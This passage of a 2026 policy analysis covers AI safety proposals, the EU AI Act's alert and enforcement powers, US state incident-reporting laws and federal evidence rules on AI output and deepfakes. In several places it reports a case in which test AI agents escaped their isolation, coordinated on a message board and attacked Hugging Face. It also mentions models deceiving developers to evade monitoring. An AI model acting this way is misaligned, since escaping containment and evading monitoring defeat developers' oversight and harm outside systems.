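Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company, as bank supervisors do in some banks. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first step, which lets others watch the company but doesn't slow it down. The second step needs competitors to cooperate and the US government to exempt them from antitrust law, which normally bars rivals from agreeing to limit output.

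The evaluators were supposed to have desks, badges, company computers and the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators as well. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully delivered the access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators with proper access could have checked what outsiders can't see, such as when a training run starts or whether a security team has passed on what it noticed in May.

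On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, asking Congress to write rules into law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. The government could block a model that testers judged unsafe. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, about four to six times Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

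Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, arguing that less careful rivals would carry on. A law avoids that problem because it applies to the rivals too. Amodei still rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" and worried that authoritarian states would get ahead.

Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours later. Besides proof of safeguards at each agreed threshold, they want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. For measuring capability they favour perplexity, used alongside other tests. A model's perplexity shows how badly it predicts the next piece of a text:

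P = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(i))

Here N is the number of pieces in the text and p(i) is the probability the model gave piece i before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Better predictions give a lower perplexity.

Perplexity is useful for following one company's progress because it changes fairly smoothly as models improve. It is less suitable for an agreement between companies because it depends on how each model divides text into pieces. Suppose two equally good models each give the same sentence a total probability of 2^−40. If one model divides the sentence into 10 pieces, the average piece gets a probability of 2^−4 and the perplexity is 16. If the other divides it into 20 pieces, the perplexity is 4. Companies could correct for this difference, but they would also need to agree on the test text and make sure no model had seen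 it in training.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies. Perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The essay doesn't set an initial limit, name an organisation to check compliance, set a penalty for breaking the agreement or give governments a specific role. If a company in such an agreement secretly continued training, its competitors might not find out until it released the model.

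On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks, according to Business Standard. The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

### The White House and Congress

President Trump rejected the September appeal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

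On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary self-regulation accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI restarted its tests in July without understanding what the agents were doing. But the accord is not legally binding and doesn't require anyone to slow down. It is closer to the first step of Amodei's plan than to the second.

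By December, Congress had more ambitious proposals before it. Early in September, before Amodei's essay, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI of superhuman intelligence and suspend the development of advanced models until a new federal regulator existed. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and dissolution for companies, according to SMARTmania. On 30 November, Casar was still promoting the bill as a more effective answer than executives' blog posts.

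Three narrower bills, which thezvi identifies as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, were closer to becoming law. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, a Bloomberg story, reports that lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. The bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Amodei and OpenAI support all three.

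None of the three would directly slow an American developer. Amodei's justification, which connects them to the appeals, is that a larger lead over China would make an American slowdown less risky. If Congress passed only these three, it would adopt the part of his programme that restricts a foreign competitor and leave out the parts that restrict Anthropic.

The Business Times said broader legislation had become more likely because Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections and the public was increasingly worried about AI. If a safety law passes in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the break-in, the executives' warnings and the change in Congress each contributed.

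### Who benefits from the warnings?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture". He meant that large companies would get rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors can't. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. Sacks was particularly concerned about the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use, since each might need its own assessment.

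AI safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify to remove most of the safeguards. That is a good reason to watch such models, but it doesn't answer Sacks, because rules that covered every small model would increase the burden he describes.

A capability threshold is a better answer to the objection. OpenAI's 2023 proposal exempted models below a significant level of capability from licences and audits. A law could do the same, and most of the businesses Sacks mentions would then pay nothing. The objection would still apply to a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because it would face the full cost as it approached the threshold. Large developers would also have a strong interest in where Congress set the threshold and how it measured capability, and OpenAI has already suggested a measure based on its own research.

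Some of Amodei's demands don't fit the accusation well. A company that wanted comfortable rules would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to protect it from lawsuits if it complied. thezvi quotes him opposing both. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and developers to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes. Anthropic would be taking a real risk, even if it expects to win such lawsuits more often than its competitors.

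Other critics accept that AI needs stricter control but distrust the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He and Sacks both distrust the large developers, but Sacks concludes that the government should impose fewer rules, while Karpf thinks companies should have less say over the rules.

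The warnings can also divert attention. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of threats to humanity pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as the military use of AI to kill people. The break-in belongs among the existing dangers because it had already happened. Somebody is responsible for such an incident, so companies have an interest in quickly shifting attention to a future danger that nobody is responsible for yet.

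In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a short commentary on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) raises a more practical doubt about whether the proposed measures would reduce the danger Amodei describes. Some of them probably would. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have recognised the message board in May, and a rule requiring staff to stop a test until they can explain such activity could have prevented the break-in. The 90-day wait before using a model to build the next one addresses a different danger. It would not have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which escaped from an ordinary test.

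The break-in is hard to dismiss as a sales technique. Hugging Face detected the attack and published its findings before it knew which company's agents were responsible, and it had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models. Amodei's prediction about the internet depends far more on his own judgement. He extrapolates from one incident to more capable agents, and assumes that developers won't have learned to control them. By his timetable, agents that capable could exist between March and September 2027.

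## Reporting duties and alert channels in law

Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the US government by chance, during a call about another matter. The law can instead specify who must report a danger, to whom and how quickly. The European Union has the most formal route for warnings about AI models. California requires developers to report certain incidents, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and Britain relies on companies' promises. None of these arrangements requires the authority that receives a warning to act on it.

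### The EU's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a qualified alert on two grounds, set out in the European Commission's *Article 90*. The first is that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The second is that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, which determines which models present systemic risk and therefore carry the heaviest duties. This second ground allows the panel to point out a powerful model that the Commission has overlooked.

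To issue an alert, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that one of these is true, so it doesn't have to wait for damage. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a point of contact at the company that provides the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but sending it requires a simple majority of the whole panel, or 31 of 60 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it, according to Springlex's copy of the provision, *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It must decide whether to launch any measures, and it closes the alert if it decides not to.

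Panel members may find it harder to gather evidence for an alert than to win the votes to issue one. Most are academics, who can't inspect a company's unreleased models or internal logs. They can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if a third of the panel, or 20 members, supports the request. The AI Office judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it. The office therefore controls much of the evidence for an alert and also decides how to respond to the alert.

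The regulation also provides payment for experts who lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office has requested. Experts are apparently not paid for alerts they start on their own initiative, although those alerts are the most likely to contain information the office doesn't already have.

### What "may" means

An alert can trigger several powers. 高 (2026) lists the main ones in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, and Stan (2026) gives the size of the fines in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

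| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information from the developer |
| 92 | It can evaluate the model and demand access to it |
| 93 | It can require corrective measures, up to taking the model off the market |
| 94 | The developer has procedural rights |
| 101 | The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

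For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. That is enough to matter to any company.

Under Article 90, however, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after informing the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission must decide within two weeks, and it can lawfully decide to close the alert.

This discretion is sensible because thirty-one experts can be wrong, and the Fable 5 order showed how much a hasty withdrawal harms people who had nothing to do with the danger. If every alert triggered a recall, cautious members would also be reluctant to vote for an alert.

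The lack of publicity is harder to defend. The regulation's list of what the panel's secretariat must publish includes members' interests, the panel's opinions and the conclusions of its hearings, but not qualified alerts. The AI Office could apparently close an alert without anyone outside hearing of it. Officials in Brazil also choose which deforestation alerts to follow up, but the public can see how much forest is under alert and ask why officials did not follow up.

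### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission appointed all 60 members at once (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They include Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect two months later, 12 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

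| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The Commission appoints the panel |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role in the break-in |
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin |
| 24 or 29 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 9 October | The panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 6 November | The AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents |
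| 23 November | The panel holds its second regular meeting |

Lawyers date the first requests to either 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set of questions covered safety, security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release, and another covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

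The start date probably prompted these requests more than the break-in did, since it was already set in law and the questions covered duties that developers had been under for a year. The November questions are much easier to connect to the incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Panel members contributed some of the questions.

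The November questions came 108 days after OpenAI's admission and 96 days after the powers began. They came four weeks after the panel's special meeting, whereas a qualified alert would have required the AI Office to decide on its next step within two weeks. The panel thus influenced what the Commission did without using its formal power, but the Commission might have acted anyway, because officials had already said in July that they might follow up more formally.

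By early December there was no public sign of a qualified alert or of a fine on a developer of general-purpose models. The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions neither. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil society groups were still urging the EU to move from requests to evaluations, market removal and fines. Some reports overstated what the EU had done. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the requests an investigation, but Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step.

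The panel did not necessarily fail by staying silent. It was still planning its first work on cyber risk, biological weapons and loss of control, and an alert about Hugging Face would have repeated what was already widely reported. A better test will come when the panel knows of a danger that the public doesn't, but the public may not be able to see whether the panel then alerts the AI Office.

Money and politics also affect how an authority uses its discretion. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a law other than the AI Act, and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Nobody has shown that this slowed the AI Office. But a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would cause diplomatic friction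 that a request for information wouldn't.

### Did the companies tell Brussels?

The AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Accounts conflict on how well this worked in July. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company's blog post.

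OpenAI had little time to give a useful early warning in that case. It did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, so it could have told Brussels about its role no more than about a day before it told everyone else.

In November, Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had filed reports, but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A stricter reporting duty would not help much with that, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed or understood.

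It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts think it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Under that interpretation, the Commission could deal with the July incident, but only after the escape. The rules would still not cover the riskiest period for an internal research model, when the company is deciding how well to contain it.

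### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American state law aimed at frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. Both rely on incident reports, and their fines are much smaller than the EU's.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
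| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 cuts the reporting deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.005 percent of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, so bad publicity would probably do such a developer more harm.

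The deadlines would not have sped up disclosure in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI told the public before either one would have passed. If it had discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, its report would have been due by 23 July under New York's rule and by 4 August under California's.

OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in to California. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, object that the EU and Californian definitions mostly cover only incidents that have already caused harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, so a developer could know that its most dangerous model had been stolen and have nothing to report until that harm occurred. To count as a catastrophe under the law, a single incident must kill or seriously injure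 more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Gomez and colleagues identify one reporting trigger in SB 53 that does not require confirmed harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The law excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour, and the deception must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI's agents evaded their isolation in a test designed to measure hacking. OpenAI's lawyers and the state's could easily disagree about whether the agents deceived the company or only did things it failed to notice.

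SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. This duty is closer to a capability alert, since the summaries could warn the state before anything goes wrong. But the office ordinarily deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and the law does not give it the power to halt a training run.

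The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, covered in the section on thresholds, concerns another part of the law, SB 53's requirement that large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Breaking a voluntary promise can therefore violate state law. The Midas Project can accuse OpenAI of such a violation, but only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The attorney general, an elected official, has the same kind of discretion as the Commission.

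OpenAI argued in its defence that its framework was ambiguous. If that defence succeeds, the law gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. Regulators could counter this by specifying the minimum that developers must promise, but they would then be writing the safety rules that SB 53 leaves to the companies.

### Britain's informal channel

In October 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee what they would do if AISI or the intelligence services (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ) warned them that a model was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

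Tom Duff Gordon, who heads OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company would check such a warning immediately and give it the highest priority. He said OpenAI "could" pause the model's deployment or training, or decide not to release it, if it controlled the model. Lord Booth Smith, speaking for Anthropic, went further and said the company would withdraw a model from the market if any of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

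Both pledges leave the decision with the company. Duff Gordon described what OpenAI was able to do, and Booth Smith's promise depends on Anthropic finding the evidence convincing. In June, the US government had already failed to convince Anthropic that it should withdraw Fable 5. The British agencies may be better at explaining their concerns, since AISI tests frontier models and could show a developer exactly what it had found. Intelligence services find this harder, because their most persuasive evidence may reveal a source.

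The representatives also pointed out that other companies sometimes run the models on their own infrastructure, where the developer can't simply switch them off. A British warning would then also have to reach those companies, which had not made the promises.

An informal channel is faster because AISI can telephone a developer without a vote of 31 experts or a legal argument about whether a model is on the market. It may be the fastest arrangement for a company that wants to cooperate. It offers little against a company that is unwilling, or that becomes unwilling once it sees how much revenue it would lose by withdrawing the model.

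### Borrowing from bank supervision

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a system that would tie warnings to safeguards chosen in advance. The proposal is modeled on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital to absorb losses. Supervisors also watch for dangers that build up across many banks, which no single bank can see.

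Mehta's system covers models that developers use internally. Its first layer adapts the design of Kraprayoon and colleagues. A government clearinghouse, separate from the one for software flaws, would receive reports and pass them to working groups on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have a written plan ready, such as isolating a network or revoking access.

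The second layer sets the size of each developer's safeguards. One of its measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems. A model with a high score would need stronger safeguards, such as tighter network isolation, fewer tools or more audits.

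Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = Σ h(i) × w(i) × a(i)

Here h(i) is the number of hours tester i spent, w(i) is a weight for independence and a(i) is a weight for access. Mehta suggests, as placeholders, an access weight of 1 for testers who can inspect the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it requests. Suppose a fully independent outside group (w = 1) spends 1,000 hours with the lowest access, and a company team with w = 0.5 spends 1,000 hours with full access. The outside group adds 200 weighted hours and the company team adds 500. A developer that gives outside testers little access would therefore get little credit for their work and would need larger safeguards to compensate.

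A third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

The Hugging Face case exposes a weakness in the first formula. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so their reach, R, would have looked tiny. If R had been officially set at 0.01 but was really 0.5 once the agents got onto the internet, the true score would have been 50 times the official one. Mehta anticipates part of the problem by proposing a minimum R for very capable models and a new score whenever reach changes, but the score will be updated only if somebody notices the change.

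Developers could also choose flattering values. Banks have done the same with their own risk models, so the Basel rules set a floor. If a bank's model puts its risk-weighted assets at €50 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank must count at least €72.5 billion. Mehta similarly proposes giving evaluators standard tables for autonomy and reach, and publishing the developer's score beside the standard one.

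Mehta takes a middle course on discretion. A model that crosses a danger threshold in testing could trigger tighter controls immediately. A public index would track how fast capabilities are rising across the industry, and the coordinator would have to explain its decision in light of the index but could still depart from it. Mehta calls this "guided discretion". It would improve on Article 90 in one important respect, by requiring an authority that did nothing to say so and give its reasons.

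It would not solve the problem of an authority that has no powers or does not want to use them. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot with the Bureau of Industry and Security and CAISI, but acknowledges that neither has a mandate to demand incident reports or enforce the system. Mehta also warns that officials could use safety reports to punish a company that has fallen out of favour. That worry seems plausible after the Fable order, which came during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Mehta's remedies include court review, limits on how officials use the data and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

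Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. Nobody can audit a model's capability the way auditors check a bank's balance sheet. Central banks can rescue a failing bank with emergency loans, but no equivalent exists for a model that has escaped. The formulas may therefore look more exact than they are. Mehta rightly wants to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them, which means they are not ready for the models of 2026.

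### When an alert should cross borders

Gomez and colleagues address the earlier step of deciding which incidents deserve international attention. Their framework arranges eight criteria in a flowchart that sorts each case into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Escalated cases call for coordination between countries, while alerts call for sharing information or offering help.

The part most relevant here is a short list of events that trigger escalation whether or not anyone has been hurt:

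- a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone removes a model's weights without permission;
- the developer loses control of a model.

The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report certain diseases. A country must report even one case of smallpox, and no official has to decide first whether it is serious.

Other criteria let assessors group small incidents with the same cause and judge them together. For example, the researchers cite an estimate that the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Any one image might be rated as moderate, but the whole set is plainly severe. European rules already require financial firms to combine related computer failures in this way.

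The researchers tried the framework on ten cases. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". So small a set, chosen by the designers themselves, can reveal gaps in the framework but can't establish how often it would miss a real danger.

Some results show how much the classification still depends on judgement. One case listed under loss of control, in which an autonomous agent pursued its own aims, was rated only an "alert", even though loss of developer control is supposed to trigger escalation automatically. The assessors evidently did not think the case met that description. Others could reasonably disagree, but a developer with a product to protect would have a strong reason to accept the lower rating.

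An automatic trigger thus moves the discretion to whoever classifies the event. This is still some progress, because asking "has the developer lost control of this model?" leaves less room for delay than asking whether action would be proportionate, and an outsider can check the answer later. On 27 June, when OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the agents' message board, they would have had to answer that question before letting the test continue. They might have answered it wrongly, and even a correct answer would only have sent the case to other governments, since the framework does not specify which of them must act or what it must do.

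## Courts and warnings about AI

A regulator can open an inquiry the same day it hears of a danger, but a judge has to wait until somebody brings a case and then decide it on the evidence the parties present, often long after the events. A warning about AI can still change what courts do. The judiciary may rewrite its rules of evidence in response, an injured person may use the warning to show that a company knew of a danger, or a business may ask a judge to strike down a government order that relied on it.

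### Evidence from a machine

The Federal Rules of Evidence determine what a jury in an American federal court may see. An advisory committee of judges and lawyers drafts changes, which must then get past a second committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress (Mondaq, *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*). The advisory committee has been studying AI since 2023. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), distinguishes between evidence that everyone agrees came from AI and evidence that somebody may have faked with it.

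Suppose a patient's lawyer wants to prove that a doctor missed a tumour. If the lawyer calls an expert who used a diagnostic program, Rule 702 requires the lawyer to show that the expert's conclusion rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If the lawyer instead submits the program's report without an expert, Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. A technician who ran the program without knowing how it works could present the result, and the doctor's lawyer couldn't cross-examine the program.

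Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the tests of Rule 702 to the program's output. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department opposed, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the rule as written, 27 called for changes and 27 opposed it. The published text applied to all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple instruments such as thermometers. A trial lawyers' association feared it would cover surveillance footage and location data that courts admit every day. Others expected it to favour whichever side could afford a technical expert.

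The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 to cover only AI. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude it, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that its error rate is low. Even the developers of large AI models can't fully explain individual answers, so for those models the decision would depend on testing. The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system.

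The Justice Department and federal public defenders gave the committee different answers about whether the problem exists yet. The department called it anticipatory and said it would rather have no Rule 707. The defenders said evidence of the kind the rule covers was already turning up in their cases. They had no objection to software that merely copies the contents of a phone, but they said a program that then infers from the messages who the key contacts are is doing an expert's work. Prosecutors present much of this evidence and defenders' clients face it, so neither side is neutral about how urgent the rule is.

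### Evidence that may be fake

The committee's other draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes, which are images, recordings or documents fabricated with AI and presented as genuine. The present test for authenticity is easy to pass. A party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, such as testimony from a witness who recognises the people in it. That made sense when convincing fakes were expensive, but a witness can now sincerely recognise someone in a video of an event that never happened.

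The draft would add two steps:

1. The party challenging the video must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it. An accusation alone is not enough.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the video must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine.

If a judge thinks a video has a 40 percent chance of being genuine, the jury will probably still see it under the present rule, because reasonable jurors could disagree with the judge. Under the draft, the judge would exclude it after a successful challenge. Furman told the committee that jurors find it hard to disregard a recording of a defendant doing something, which is a good reason to keep a probable fake away from them.

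The first step is the weak part. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could produce evidence of fabrication if the best fakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who prepares the committee's drafts, answered that the circumstances may reveal a fake, such as which device a file came from or what was stored beside it. Furman had the opposite worry, that a defendant might need only a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. If judges require strong evidence of fabrication, they will admit good fakes, but if they accept weak evidence, a party with a genuine video may have to hire an expert whenever its opponent is willing to swear that the video is fake.

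Courts have already reached conflicting results without draft Rule 901(c). A New York appeals court excluded a video as a deepfake, and a dissenting judge objected that the majority was making parties prove in every case that their evidence is not fake. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. Capra thought the rule would have changed both outcomes.

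### Fifteen judges out of 931

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish Rule 901(c) and not to send the revised Rule 707 out for further comment. It chose to wait on deepfakes mainly because hardly any had come up. The Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research body, had surveyed every federal trial judge. Of the 931 who replied, 15 (1.6 percent) had faced a deepfake challenge. A narrow majority of the judges who had never faced one still thought the rules should change.

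The survey is good evidence that federal judges are not yet struggling with these disputes, but not that deepfakes are rare, because a fake that nobody questions leads to no dispute. One judge described a defendant who pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by fabricating audiovisual evidence, but only after that evidence had led to another person's indictment. The survey also left out state courts, where Furman suggested the problem may appear first, for example in family cases.

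Members who opposed a rule had better arguments than the survey. Judges have always dealt with forgeries, some very hard to detect. Presenting fake evidence is a crime, which deters people. A special procedure might also encourage lawyers to allege deepfakes, because even a weak allegation can delay a trial. Several members wanted to see real cases before writing a rule, so they would know what they were regulating.

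Waiting is a problem because a rule takes years to come into force, even once it is drafted. The committee wants to keep a finished text ready to use "without delay" when it is needed. Furman told his colleagues that even if they published Rule 901(c) that summer, it could not take effect before 1 December 2028. They put off the decision for a year, which moved the earliest date to about the end of 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) likewise puts Rule 707 more than three years away. If deepfakes become common in 2027, having a text ready will save the committee some months of argument, but judges will still work under the old rule for two years or more.

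The committee also did not say how many cases, or what kind, would persuade it to publish. Publishing early would have been a fairly low-risk precaution, since the committee can still drop a proposal after the comments come in, as its treatment of Rule 707 shows. One member replied that lawyers expect the committee to believe in any draft it publishes. This concern about the committee's reputation is reasonable, but small compared with a two-year gap.

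### The October warnings

The committee invited technology experts to its next meeting, in Boston on 15 October. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* reports that Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, did not expect there to be any scientific way to detect AI-generated images in the future. Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta, said that people can no longer tell the newest models' output from authentic material, and that such output costs almost nothing to make.

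This was a nearly ideal capability alert, because people with direct knowledge of the technology described a new ability in person to the body responsible for the rule. A company that sells image generators has some reason to praise their realism, but the claim was consistent with Capra's statement to the committee in May that AI developers themselves could not build a reliable detector. The chair replied that the courts had not seen many such cases, despite many predictions.

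*Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that speakers on the Rule 707 panel struggled with the rule's scope, particularly with distinguishing "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software, and that the committee seemed divided over deepfakes. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). Another federal committee was due to consider in October whether to require lawyers to certify their use of AI in court filings, but its own papers recommended against the requirement.

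Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that the judiciary's policymaking body mentioned deepfakes when it opposed two bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms. It already opposed cameras, so the warning probably changed its argument but not its position.

### Managing without a new rule

A California case supports the members who think judges can cope. In Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield, the plaintiffs submitted videos in which a supposed witness spoke in a monotone and the mouth movements did not match the words. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) reports that the judge noticed these and other oddities, concluded that AI had altered some of the exhibits and dismissed the case permanently. This penalty is severe enough that it should discourage others from submitting similar evidence.

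But those fakes were crude. The judge had "lingering suspicions" about many other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them. A judge who detects fakes by watching closely will catch fewer as they improve, which is what the speakers in Boston warned about.

Canadian courts have met the reverse problem, which lawyers call the liar's dividend. Once everyone knows that videos can be faked, a guilty person can claim that a real one is fake. In R. v. Flett, the accused claimed that Snapchat videos of them waving a handgun were deepfakes. The court found that the accused had only raised the "spectre of AI", and noted that the people in the videos looked like the accused did when police arrested them. Warnings about deepfakes may make this defence more believable, so a court that takes the warnings seriously has to guard against both accepting fake videos and rejecting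 real ones. The Canadian Judicial Council's *Guidance for Canadian Judges on Evaluating Digital Media Evidence* covers both errors.

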